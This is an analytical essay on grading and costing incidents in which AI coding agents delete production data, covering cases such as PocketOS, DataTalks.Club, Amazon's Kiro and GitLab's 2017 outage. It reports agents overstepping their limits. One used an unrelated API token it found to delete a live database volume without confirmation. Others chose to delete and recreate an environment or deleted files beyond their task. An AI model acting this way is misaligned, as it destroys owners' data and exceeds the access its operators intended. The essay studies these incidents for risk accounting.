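Agreement depends less on the number of categories than on what people have to judge, at least in *Development and evaluation of the pharmacist intervention evaluation (PIE) system*, a study of how pharmacists in Chinese hospitals classify problems with drugs. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.42 for the severity of a problem but 0.86 for whether it had been resolved. The study attributes the low figure to the subjectivity of judging clinical impact, particularly for potential problems. Whether someone reversed a deletion is a similar question to whether a problem has been resolved, so people would probably agree on which events belong in the third category. Agreeing on the two grades would be harder, especially when judging potential severity.

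Training can make severity ratings much more consistent. Three pharmacists in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* classified the same patient records and discussed their differences before they started collecting data. Their lowest kappa for the potential severity of prescribing errors was then 0.76, and it was 1.0 when the researchers tested them again a year later. But agreement is much easier to reach among three colleagues who train together than among hundreds of companies that each fill in a form on their own.

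There is less evidence for AI incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* state that two annotators classified every incident independently before a peer review, but do not report how often the two agreed.

Even moderate disagreement adds up when a form requires several judgements. Suppose two people agree on the category of 95% of events, the actual severity of 80% and the potential severity of 70%. If their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three fields for only about 53% of events. This is a good reason to keep the grades coarse and to analyse each field separately instead of treating every combination as its own class.

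It is a weaker reason not to collect the information. The 2007 researchers merged nine categories into six after the participants had answered, and a register can likewise merge its grades if they prove unreliable, but it can't split a single label into two grades years later, when the people who knew what happened have moved on. Recording two grades makes the form longer, and Dixon and Frase argue that practical, efficient taxonomies encourage reporting more than sophisticated ones do. Potential severity is probably the field people would most often leave blank, since it takes the most thought and describes something that didn't happen.

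## Whether downtime and repair work are harm, and how to count them

Almost every recovered action takes up somebody's time. If downtime and repair work count as harm, most recovered actions are incidents, though many are small. Otherwise, a company could be offline for a day and truthfully report that its agent harmed nobody. People using a scheme with two severity grades also have to decide whether to count downtime and repair work, because they have to grade the harm that occurred.

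Downtime and repair work also raise separate problems. Downtime affects anyone who needed the system, including people outside the company. Repair work mostly falls on the company's own staff, who are often paid the same whether or not anything breaks.

### A day offline at DataTalks.Club

DataTalks.Club is an online community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, ran the course platform by himself on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to AWS. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he later published as alexeyondata, gives a timeline of what went wrong.

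Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers, networks and databases to match a written description. Terraform keeps a list of everything it manages in a "state file". To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev added the new website to the course platform's Terraform setup, although Claude Code had advised keeping them separate. The deletion then happened in three steps:

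1. At about 10 p.m., the agent ran `terraform plan` and `terraform apply` on a new laptop that didn't have the state file. Terraform had no record of the existing platform and began to build everything again. Grigorev stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.
2. Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied the real state file over from the old computer in an archive. The agent unpacked the archive, so the list now contained the live platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
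3. At about 11 p.m., the agent proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything on the list, as a simpler way to finish the job. Grigorev thought the list still contained only duplicates and let the command run.

The command deleted the course platform's servers, network and database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev expected to restore a nightly snapshot, but the snapshots were gone too. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev explains that deleting a managed database on AWS also deletes its backups.

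Grigorev's support plan didn't allow technical tickets, so Grigorev upgraded it at around midnight, which added about 10% to the cloud bill. Amazon's support staff answered within about 40 minutes and found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see. They needed about a day to make it available. The platform was back online at around 10 p.m. on 27 February. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows.

According to Grigorev's alexeyondata post, AWS "restored everything", but some data may not have been recovered. The post lists the last nightly backup at 2 a.m. on the day of the deletion, while an image caption reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Report 7027* (2026) lists it at 00:24. If Amazon's copy was that backup, it lacked at least 21 hours of submissions. Grigorev doesn't say when Amazon's copy was made or how many rows the table had before the deletion, so the row count doesn't show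 whether anything is missing.

The only expense the post mentions is the support upgrade. The people who lost most that day were probably the participants in the current data engineering course, who were working through its final modules and couldn't use the platform. The course was free, so they lost no money, and Grigorev doesn't report any lost sales. On a strict reading of the OECD's headings, the event was an incident because of the support fee. If Grigorev had already been paying for that support, the same day offline might have involved no listed harm, unless his own working time counts.

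That is odd, since the learners would have been without the platform for just as long. It suggests that a scheme shouldn't measure downtime only by its financial cost.

### Amazon's Kiro tool and the Cost Explorer interruption

An earlier case involves infrastructure rather than a lost database. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper's four sources said engineers had let Kiro make changes without a second person's approval. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

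Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of the company's 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". In the Reuters story carried by The Standard, a spokesperson called the December event "brief". Amazon gave no duration in its statements, so it neither confirmed nor directly denied the 13 hours.

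Amazon's explanation of the cause doesn't settle whether this was an AI incident, because the OECD definition covers the use of an AI system as well as its malfunction. An engineer who gives an agent excessive permissions can still cause an AI incident. It is harder to decide whether the interruption harmed anyone. Many customers probably check their cloud spending only occasionally, and someone who found the page unavailable could have looked again the next day. The absence of inquiries is fairly good evidence that the harm was small, but it can't show that there was none. These accounts don't explain how the service came back.

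According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon disputes that the event was an outage. But it said in its reply that it reviews errors to "learn from any incident (just like this one), irrespective of customer impact". Amazon therefore called the event an incident while maintaining that customers had barely noticed it, much as Google writes postmortems for short outages.

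### Whether repair work counts as harm

Downtime is harm if somebody needed the system and couldn't use it. That was true for the learners at DataTalks.Club but not for the furniture shop at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Repair work is harder to classify because it can be necessary even when nobody outside the company needed the system.

When salaried staff do repair work, the company loses the other work they would have done. A technician who spends three hours restoring a database has to put off something else, such as setting up a new colleague's laptop. In *Middleton*, the Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that their time shouldn't count because the company pays them the same either way.

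Another objection is that counting repair work makes careful companies look worse. Suppose two companies restore the same kind of database. One spends ten hours checking the restored records against its invoices, and the other spends only ten minutes checking. The careful company would report far more harm, although its customers are probably safer. Counting only a reasonable amount of checking would reduce this problem, but people would then have to agree on what is reasonable.

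Some repair capacity is also part of the ordinary cost of running a system. A company that pays an engineer $300 a week to be on call pays it even in a quiet week, so the payment is a cost of being prepared, like the price of the backup itself. If the engineer earns an extra $400 for working through the night to reverse a deletion, that $400 is a cost of the deletion.

These arguments suggest that repair work takes real time and money but is weak evidence that a harmful event occurred. If the furniture shop's technician spends an hour on Monday morning confirming that the 3 a.m. restore was complete, it would be strange for that hour to turn a near-miss into an incident. A $1,500 contractor's bill is different, because the shop has plainly lost money. A register could reasonably count an event as an incident if it led to overtime or outside payments, and use ordinary staff hours only to grade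 its severity. This line is somewhat arbitrary, since a company with its own database specialist would avoid an invoice that a smaller company has to pay. But the register would still record the specialist's hours, so anyone who disagreed with the line could apply a different one.

### The parts of the bill

A full count of what a recovered action cost has six parts:

- **Downtime** is the profit lost because people couldn't use the system. Sales that customers merely postponed don't count.
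- **Repair work** is the time staff spent finding the problem, restoring the system and checking the result.
- **The recovery gap** is the value of records that nobody could bring back. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 confused a live environment with a test one and backups saved only part of the data.
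- **Redone work** is the time staff spent re-entering records they could reconstruct, or repeating work that a rollback overwrote.
- **Fees** are payments to contractors, support providers, banks and others for help with the recovery, along with any contractual penalties.
- **Losses to third parties** are costs that customers, suppliers or others bore themselves. If the company compensates them, the same loss should appear only once.

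The total is the *gross cost*:

gross cost = downtime + repair work + recovery gap + redone work + fees + losses to third parties

The company's own *net cost* leaves out losses that third parties bore themselves and deducts whatever the company got back, for example from an insurer:

net cost = gross cost − losses borne by third parties − money the company got back

Suppose a small company rents out building tools and takes bookings by phone and at its counter. On Tuesday at 10:00, an agent that is supposed to remove duplicate bookings deletes the whole booking table. Staff restore the database at 15:00 from a snapshot made at 6:00, before the company opened. Eighteen bookings made that morning are missing. Staff reconstruct 14 of them from confirmation emails, but the other four customers gave no email address. The rollback also discards two hours of updates a clerk made to the price list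 after the deletion, because the prices are in the same database.

| Part of the bill | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime | 30 hires expected in five hours; 12 customers come back later; 18 lost hires × $40 profit | $720 |
| Repair work | 8 staff hours × $45 | $360 |
| Recovery gap | 4 lost bookings × $40 profit | $160 |
| Redone work | 2 hours for the bookings and 2 for the prices, × $45 | $180 |
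| Fees | An outside database contractor | $900 |
| Losses to third parties | Two building crews wait half a day for an excavator | $1,400 |
| **Gross cost** | | **$3,720** |

The company's own share is $2,320. If its insurer pays $1,000 and the agent's supplier refunds $500, the net cost is $820.

The $1,500 helps the company but doesn't reduce the total harm, because the insurer and the supplier now bear that part of the cost. Deducting compensation when counting harm mostly hides who paid for it. But if an agent pays the wrong person $5,000 and that person returns it, nobody is out the money any more, so it makes sense to deduct the returned amount.

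In this example, counting salaries affects the total less than counting the building crews' loss. Leaving out all 12 staff hours would reduce the gross cost by $540, to $3,180. Leaving out the crews' loss would reduce it by $1,400, and the company might never hear about that loss unless the crews complained. Salaries matter more in milder cases, where staff time may be the only cost.

Such a bill is incomplete for DataTalks.Club, because alexeyondata gives the support upgrade only as a percentage and puts no price on the many hours of work. The call with Amazon alone took 40 to 60 minutes. Grigorev also used the rebuild to simplify the setup, replacing several load balancers (which spread traffic across servers) with one. A full count of the deletion's costs would have to exclude improvements that Grigorev would have wanted anyway.

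### Gross and net loss in banking

Banks have long counted losses from mistakes, because these losses can affect how much capital regulators require them to hold. *Gross loss* is the loss before any recoveries, and *net loss* is the loss after them. Here "recovery" means getting money back, not restoring data.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) specifies how EU banks should record losses from operational risk, which includes failed processes and systems. Banks above a certain size must compile these losses but should leave out "rapidly recovered" ones, meaning those they recover within five working days. In a separate calculation of operating expenses, banks deduct recoveries from other sources but not insurance payments, so a bank can't make its mistakes look cheaper by buying more insurance. Regulation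 Tomorrow (2026), a blog on financial regulation, reports that the rules appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 3 September 2026 as Regulation 2026/1167, with entry into force on 23 September.

Suppose a bank's AI agent sends €400,000 to the wrong company on Monday, and the company returns it all on Thursday. The bank would leave the loss out of its data. If the company took three weeks to return the money, that exclusion would no longer apply, even though the bank would still have recovered the full amount.

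Of these schemes, this rule comes closest to cancelling a loss because somebody reversed it quickly, so it gives the near-miss position some support. But it doesn't transfer well to deleted data. A fast restore doesn't recover the hours staff spent on it or the time customers couldn't use the database, so it isn't a rapid recovery in the banking sense. The rule also decides only what belongs in a set of financial losses, so a bank could leave out the €400,000 and still treat the mistaken payment as an incident for other purposes.

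### DORA's thresholds for cost and duration

A different set of EU rules counts what happened before the recovery. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how banks, payment companies and other financial firms deal with IT failures. They must report "major" incidents, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which is in force, sets the thresholds. Three of them are directly relevant to downtime and repair:

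| What the firm measures | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Duration of the incident | More than 24 hours |
| Downtime of services that support critical or important functions | More than 2 hours |
| Costs and losses to the firm | More than €100,000 |

The first two belong to a single criterion, so an incident that exceeds both meets only one. The other criteria include the share of clients affected, the effects in other EU countries and data losses. An incident is normally major if it affected critical services and met at least two criteria.

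Firms add up their costs "without accounting for financial recoveries", so an insurance payment doesn't lower the total. These costs include lost revenue, compensation to customers, contractual penalties, outside help with the repair, and staff costs such as overtime. They exclude day-to-day running costs, insurance premiums and improvements made after the incident. Grigorev's new backup system would be excluded as an improvement. The support upgrade was partly a recovery cost and partly a lasting improvement, so one could argue for counting only some of it.

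The regulation is unclear on whether to count the time of a salaried technician who makes the repair during normal hours. "Staff costs" could include that time, but the technician's salary is also a day-to-day running cost. The list covers only costs that the firm itself incurred, so it would exclude the building crews' $1,400 unless the firm compensated them.

Firms measure downtime from when a service becomes fully or partly unavailable until operations return to their previous level. This is stricter than counting only until the data is restored. If the interruption delayed a service, downtime continues until the firm has fully provided it. For example, if a payment system is restored at noon but customers' morning payments don't go through until 17:00, the downtime ends at 17:00.

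An incident can therefore be major even if everything is restored. Suppose an agent deletes a payment company's customer accounts, and staff restore every record three hours later at a cost of €8,000. Until then, no customer can pay for anything. The cost is far below the €100,000 threshold, but the incident is major because the downtime exceeds two hours and the failure affects more than 10% of clients. The data might also count as lost, because the data-loss criterion covers data that was only "temporarily" inaccessible.

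DORA also counts incidents that are too small to be major on their own as one major incident if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. The smallest firms are exempt. The rule would suit AI agents well, since an agent with the same permissions and instructions could make the same mistake again. Five quick restores in a month would show that the company hasn't fixed the problem, even if each one looked harmless.

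### NIST's grades for recoverability

NIST's 2012 guide to handling computer security incidents graded recovery by the effort involved. It had four levels:

- *regular*: the time to recover is predictable, and existing staff and equipment are enough;
- *supplemented*: the time is predictable, but recovery needs additional resources;
- *extended*: the time is unpredictable, and recovery needs outside help;
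- *not recoverable*: recovery is impossible, for example because attackers have published stolen data.

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the guide in April 2025. Still, the old levels describe how predictable a recovery is and whether it needs outside help, which cost and duration miss. DataTalks.Club would have been "extended", because Grigorev needed Amazon's help and didn't know how long the restoration would take or, for a while, whether it was possible. A planned restore from a tested backup could also take a day and be "regular".

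The levels were also useful during a recovery, since staff usually know whether they need outside help long before they know the final cost. But the levels don't measure harm. A hospital's own staff might restore its patient records in a predictable six hours, which would be a "regular" recovery even if the hospital had to postpone surgeries.

### Where the grade changes

The tool-hire company example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a register grades costs below $1,000 as minor, from $1,000 to just under $10,000 as moderate, and $10,000 or more as serious. If it grades by duration instead, downtime of up to two hours is minor, up to 24 hours is moderate, and anything longer is serious. The cost limits are invented, and the time limits come from DORA, which doesn't use them as a severity scale.

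Here are two more versions of the deletion, also with invented figures. In the first, the agent deletes the bookings at 18:00 on Saturday, just after the company has closed and made a snapshot. A technician restores them by 7:00 on Monday, before the company reopens. The only cost is $180 for four hours of the technician's time.

In the second, the agent deletes the bookings at 7:00 on the Saturday of a street festival, and staff restore them at 8:30. By then the delivery truck has left without the festival's generators. The organiser loses $12,000 in sales, which the company must reimburse under its contract, and the company has another $600 in costs. Its insurer later pays $9,000.

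| Version | Grade by gross cost | Grade by net cost | Grade by duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, during opening hours | Moderate ($3,720) | Minor ($820) | Moderate (5 hours) |
| Weekend, while the company is closed | Minor ($180) | Minor ($180) | Serious (37 hours) |
| Morning of the festival | Serious ($12,600) | Moderate ($3,600) | Minor (90 minutes) |

Grading by duration gets the order almost backwards. The weekend deletion gets the highest grade although no customer needed the bookings, and the festival deletion gets the lowest although it did the most damage. Counting only the hours when people needed the system would fix the weekend case, which would count as zero hours, but not the festival case. Sharp limits between grades also cause trouble. Grigorev's timeline shows the database missing for about 23 hours, while the post elsewhere gives "exactly 24 hours", so a slightly slower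 reply from Amazon could have moved the event into the top grade.

Net cost is a sensible measure of the company's finances but a poor one of the harm the agent did, because it depends too heavily on who pays. Tuesday's grade falls from moderate to minor once the company gets back more than $1,320. A company with generous insurance would therefore report milder events than an uninsured competitor whose agent made the same mistake. Net cost also leaves out the building crews.

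Gross cost gives the most believable ranking, but it is the hardest of the three measures to determine. The company knows its own wages and fees within days, but it can only estimate what its customers lost. For the booking platform that deleted 300 hair salons' calendars, leaving out customers' losses would reduce the total from $45,600 to $600 and the grade from serious to minor. A register that uses gross cost should therefore require at least a rough estimate of outside losses.

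Even a perfect estimate of gross cost would leave out most of the harm at DataTalks.Club, because the learners lost access to something they hadn't paid for. For cases like this, a register could also record how many people needed the system while it was down, and for how long. If 200 learners had planned to work on their projects that Friday, the entry would read "200 people, one day", which describes the harm much better than a 10% increase in the founder's cloud bill.

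## How much credit to give a backup that might not have been there

Two companies can lose the same data, restore it equally fast and pay the same bill, even though one practised the restore every month and the other happened to find a copy that nobody knew about. Defenders of the near-miss label want to credit recovery as a safeguard. That is reasonable for the first company but much less so for the second, which could easily have lost the data permanently. Grading actual and potential severity separately doesn't distinguish the two companies, because they get the same grades on both.

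### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mainly car rental firms, use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On Friday 24 April 2026 (the date given by the AI Incident Database), Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. PocketOS's founder posted a long account on X the next day.

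In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says the agent found that a login credential didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a storage disk. It looked for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single command, which no one confirmed, and the volume holding the live database was deleted in nine seconds.

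Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the same command removed them. The newest backup Crane could still find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and customers could work again, but without three months of bookings and sign-ups. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from PocketOS's database, but the payment system kept billing them.

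Farrant's *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* describes an outage of more than 30 hours. But Crane's 30 hours run from the deletion to the post, and by then customers were already using the old data. The software was therefore probably completely down for less time than that, but recent bookings were missing for longer.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. Railway restored it about two days after the deletion. Cooper confirms in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Leib dates the recovery to Sunday and Farrant to Monday, perhaps because Sunday evening in the United States is already Monday in Europe. Tom's Hardware's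 *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

### Which copy Railway used

Railway, not PocketOS, recovered the three missing months of data, but what it recovered them from is less clear. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that customers can set up their own backups and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster, whether or not the customer has set up any. Leib attributes the recovery to these disaster backups.

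But Abdelwahab doesn't say outright that Railway used a disaster backup. Abdelwahab also writes in the post that the agent's command made the backups "look unavailable" on the customer's screen, which could mean that PocketOS's own backups still existed and only Railway's list of them was gone. Someone replying in Railway's forum calls the copy "a snapshot", which fits either explanation. A disaster backup seems somewhat more likely, given how much Abdelwahab emphasizes them in the post.

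How much credit the recovery deserves depends on why the data survived. Railway made its disaster backups on purpose, but to protect against fires and broken disks rather than mistaken commands. If the data survived only because an old part of Railway's software deleted the list of backups and not the backups themselves, a more thorough deletion would have destroyed it.

### Three smaller cases from 2026

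On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes and went to lunch. The agent deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Baude got the files back through Dropbox, which synchronises folders between computers. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, a less established source, adds that they came from Dropbox's version history. Synchronising alone would not have helped, because when a program deletes a file on one computer, Dropbox normally deletes it on the others too.

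The database in the July 2026 case, which was only partly restored, belonged to a personal website. According to Antipov, who relays the developer's post on Reddit, Claude Opus 5 set a tool to use the live database as its "shadow database", a scratch copy that the tool empties before work begins. The tool reset all 22 tables. Two of them, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared altogether because the outdated instructions for rebuilding the database didn't include them. The developer could recover most of the information from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site and fill it again.

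The third case may not involve an agent at all. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, from unnamed sources, that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had deleted it. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) puts the lost work at many hundreds of days. According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved. Whoever deleted the season, a backup also failed, according to TV4's programme director. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) notes that the premiere was five weeks away. TV4 moved it to 2027. The raw footage survived, so editors can remake the season by repeating the work.

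### GitLab's backups in 2017

The best-documented case of several backups failing together predates AI agents and happened at GitLab, which hosts software projects for other developers. On 31 January 2017, a GitLab engineer trying to repair a standby copy of the main database deleted the data directory on the wrong server. The engineer stopped the command within seconds, but about 300 gigabytes were already gone.

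GitLab described what happened next in *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017). The company had several ways to get its data back, and almost all of them failed:

- The standby copy was no use, because the engineer had already emptied it as part of the repair.
- A daily export to cloud storage had been failing because the export tool was too old for the database. The warning emails never arrived, since the mail system rejected them.
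- Microsoft's cloud service could take snapshots of whole disks, but GitLab had switched this on only for its file servers.

The most recent surviving copy was a snapshot that an engineer had made by hand about six hours earlier to load recent data into a test system. Without it, GitLab would have had to use an automatic snapshot that was about a day old. Copying the data back from slow disks took around 18 hours. GitLab lost about six hours of changes, which affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

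The number of backup methods is a poor guide to how safe data is. If five methods each failed one time in five, independently of each other, they would all fail together only about once in 3,000 attempts. GitLab's methods broke for different technical reasons, but nobody at the company was responsible for testing restores, so each fault could go unnoticed until the company needed to recover data.

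How much credit a backup deserves depends largely on whether someone kept it for recovery, whether anyone had tested a restore, whether the agent could delete it, and whether it lasted until people noticed the loss.

| Case | What people recovered from | Kept for recovery? | Restore tested? | Out of reach? | Lasted long enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A copy held by Railway | By Railway, perhaps; not by PocketOS | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
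| Baude's notes | Dropbox version history | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
| July database | Backups and other sources | Partly | Not reported | Partly | For most of the data |
| Television season | Raw footage only | The backup failed | Not reported | Unclear | No copy of the edit |
| GitLab | A snapshot made for testing | No | In effect, yes | Yes | Yes |

### Copies that someone kept for recovery

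Even if Railway planned its disaster backups carefully, PocketOS was lucky that a copy existed, because it could not have planned around those backups. Railway's customer documentation, *Backups*, describes only the optional backups and warns that wiping a volume deletes them all. Crane evidently didn't know of any other copy.

Baude may never have thought about Dropbox's version history either, but Dropbox advertises it, and any customer can look up what it covers. It seems fair to credit customers with a safeguard the provider has promised, even if they have never used it. They deserve no credit for a copy the provider never mentioned, although the provider can still claim some.

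GitLab's snapshot is the opposite case, because the company did make it, but for another purpose. Its age was also luck. If the engineer had wanted fresh test data a day later, the company would have lost about four times as many hours of work.

### Whether anyone had tested a restore

Testing a backup can reveal an empty folder, an outdated tool or a missing password before anybody needs the data. One full practice restore would have exposed GitLab's broken export. None of the reports on the four 2026 cases mentions a test, though whether anyone ran one is one of the most useful facts for judging if a recovery was lucky.

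There seem to be no good independent figures on how often restores fail. Many of the available figures come from companies that sell backup products, and "failure" can mean anything from permanent loss to a restore that took longer than planned. Counting news reports wouldn't give a reliable rate either, because routine restores rarely make the news and a small company that loses everything may close without telling anyone.

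An organisation can collect its own figures on restore failures, but only slowly. If it tests once a month and all twelve restores in a year succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level (0.78 to the power of 12 is about 0.05). The tests are still worth doing, mainly because most faults they find would make *every* restore fail, as when GitLab's export tool didn't work at all.

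### Whether the agent could delete the copy

PocketOS had backups made for recovery, but one command removed them along with the original data, at least from the customer's point of view. The same had happened at DataTalks.Club. Such backups may work well after a disk failure or a faulty update, but they offer very little protection against an agent that deletes the whole volume.

How much credit a backup deserves depends on what the agent could do with the passwords and permissions it could find, which may be more than anyone meant to give it. Crane and Railway disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane writes that every Railway token had full authority. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. On either account, the person who stored the token didn't know that it put the backups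 at risk.

The same problem can arise on a single computer. Cross describes an unverified case from September 2026 in which a developer told Claude Code to change only a test copy of a project. The agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 original files in 103 seconds, along with the version history that Git stores alongside them. A copy of that history on another company's server would probably have survived, unless the agent could also log in there.

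Railway has since made it harder to lose everything at once. Deletions through its API now take effect only after 48 hours, as deletions through its website already did. According to a reply in the Railway forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, the company is also separating backups from volumes.

### Whether the copy lasted until someone noticed

PocketOS noticed its loss within minutes. If an agent changes records without deleting them, the changes can go unnoticed for much longer, and providers keep old copies for only a limited time. Replit keeps seven days of history for a live database by default. Customers on any plan can shorten this to as little as six hours or turn the history off, and those on more expensive plans can extend it to 28 days.

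| History kept | Noticed after 3 hours | Noticed after a 3-day weekend | Noticed after 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Recoverable | Too late | Too late |
| 2 days | Recoverable | Too late | Too late |
| 7 days | Recoverable | Recoverable | Too late |
| 28 days | Recoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable |

Suppose an agent tidying the furniture shop's address list assigns the wrong postcode to one order in fifty. The shop might not notice the first misdirected sofa until ten days later, three days after the last correct version of the list expired under the default setting. Extending the retention period then doesn't help, because Replit cannot recreate expired history.

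Replit also offers daily snapshots, which customers can keep for 7 to 28 days depending on the plan, but it skips them while a database is unused. According to the documentation, customers who restore from the continuous history can then go back to an earlier point but not forward again, so someone who picks the wrong moment in a hurry can lose good data.

How long an organisation takes to notice damage depends partly on how often it checks its records. A shop that compares its orders with its payments every evening can manage with two days of backup history, but even 28 days may be too short for one that checks its books monthly.

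### The arithmetic of expected loss

These facts can be combined into a rough chance that recovery would work. Let *p* be that chance, judged as of the moment before the deletion. The *expected loss* is the average of the good and the bad outcome, weighted by how likely each was:

expected loss = p × loss if recovery works + (1 − p) × loss if recovery fails

Suppose a deletion costs a company $20,000 in downtime and repair work if the company recovers its data, and $500,000 if it doesn't. With a 90% chance of recovery, the expected loss is 0.9 × $20,000 + 0.1 × $500,000 = $68,000. With a 50% chance, it is 0.5 × $20,000 + 0.5 × $500,000 = $260,000.

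| Chance of recovery | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 99% | $24,800 |
| 90% | $68,000 |
| 50% | $260,000 |
| 10% | $452,000 |

If all four companies in this table recover their data, each loses $20,000. Each also had a potential severity of $500,000. Only the expected loss shows that the last company took a risk about 18 times as large as the first.

Credit for a backup should affect only the estimate of what might have happened. The $260,000 figure shouldn't replace actual severity. Nobody lost that money, so a register would be wrong to record it as harm. The figure also can't be used to argue that the actual harm was smaller. The rental firms still had to meet customers without booking records that Saturday, however good Railway's disaster backups were.

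### Judging the chance on what was known beforehand

A successful restore doesn't show that the data was never in danger. If *p* is judged after the event, it is always 100% or 0%, and the expected loss is just the actual loss. Two companies whose backups each had a 50% chance of working could then be judged differently, one as prudent and the other as reckless, only because one restore happened to succeed and the other happened to fail.

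The chance of recovery is better judged by what the organisation knew or could have found out with an ordinary check than by what people believed beforehand. Otherwise, a company that never tests anything could always claim to have been confident. GitLab's staff presumably thought that their daily export worked, but it deserves no credit because they could have found out that it didn't by opening the folder where the exports should have been. For PocketOS, a check would have turned up a three-month-old backup, a warning in Railway's documentation and no sign of another copy. Given what its founder could readily have learned, its chance of full recovery was poor, even though it got its data back.

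Railway knew more, so its estimate could reasonably have been higher. But even with a disaster backup programme, for more than a day it couldn't tell its customer whether recovery was possible, which suggests that this kind of restore was not routine.

One successful restore is also weak evidence that the next will work. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to have a good backup, which works 90% of the time, or a poor one, which works 50% of the time. The outsider would then put the chance of a successful restore at 70%. After one success, the probability that the backup is good rises from 50% to 64%, but the chance that the next restore will work rises only to 76%. A failure would have been more informative, cutting the probability of a good backup to 17%.

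Even these figures hold only if the next deletion resembles the last one. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad, 2026), another Railway customer had lost the live data of a children's education business and asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The request was refused in the reply marked as the solution. PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole volume, which Railway could reverse, but a command inside the database had deleted this customer's data, which Railway could not reverse without backups that the customer had set up. The customer complained that the PocketOS story had given the impression that "Railway protects against more than it does", and began reconstructing the data from the database's own change log.

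### Estimates or fixed steps of credit

Without independent failure rates, the expected loss is largely a guess stated in dollars, because nobody knows whether the chance of recovery was 90% or 70%. A company that reports on itself also has an incentive to guess high. Claiming 99% instead of 90% would cut the expected loss it reports from $68,000 to $24,800, and an outsider would find the claim hard to disprove.

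Rough guesses can still separate very different cases. If the chance that a backup would be there was somewhere between 70% and 90%, the expected loss is between $68,000 and $164,000. That range is wide, but all of it is far below the $452,000 expected loss for a backup with a 10% chance of being there. The method is much less useful for deciding which of two fairly good backups was better.

The alternative is a small number of fixed steps. A register would ask for facts about the copy and assign the credit itself, for example:

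| Type of copy | What the company has to show | Assumed chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | A full restore within the past six months, from a copy that the agent could not delete | 90% | $68,000 |
| Untested | A copy made for recovery, but no such test | 50% | $260,000 |
| Accidental | Only that a copy turned up | 0% | $500,000 |

The percentages are invented, so fixed steps still involve guessing, but everyone uses the same guess. If 50% turns out to be too generous for untested copies, the register's operators can correct every past entry at once, provided they recorded the type of copy as well as the result. Instead of arguing about a probability, companies would argue about whether a test took place, which they can settle with a dated log.

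One drawback of fixed steps is that a restore tested 179 days ago would earn far more credit than one tested 181 days ago. A company could also test a single small table and call that a restore, so the register should require a full one. The steps also fit some copies badly. GitLab's snapshot wasn't made as a backup, but its engineers regularly loaded such snapshots into a test system, so they knew that the data was readable and how to use it. Zero credit is too harsh for that copy, but it is close enough for most accidental copies, and it avoids rewarding a company for a discovery that surprised its own staff.

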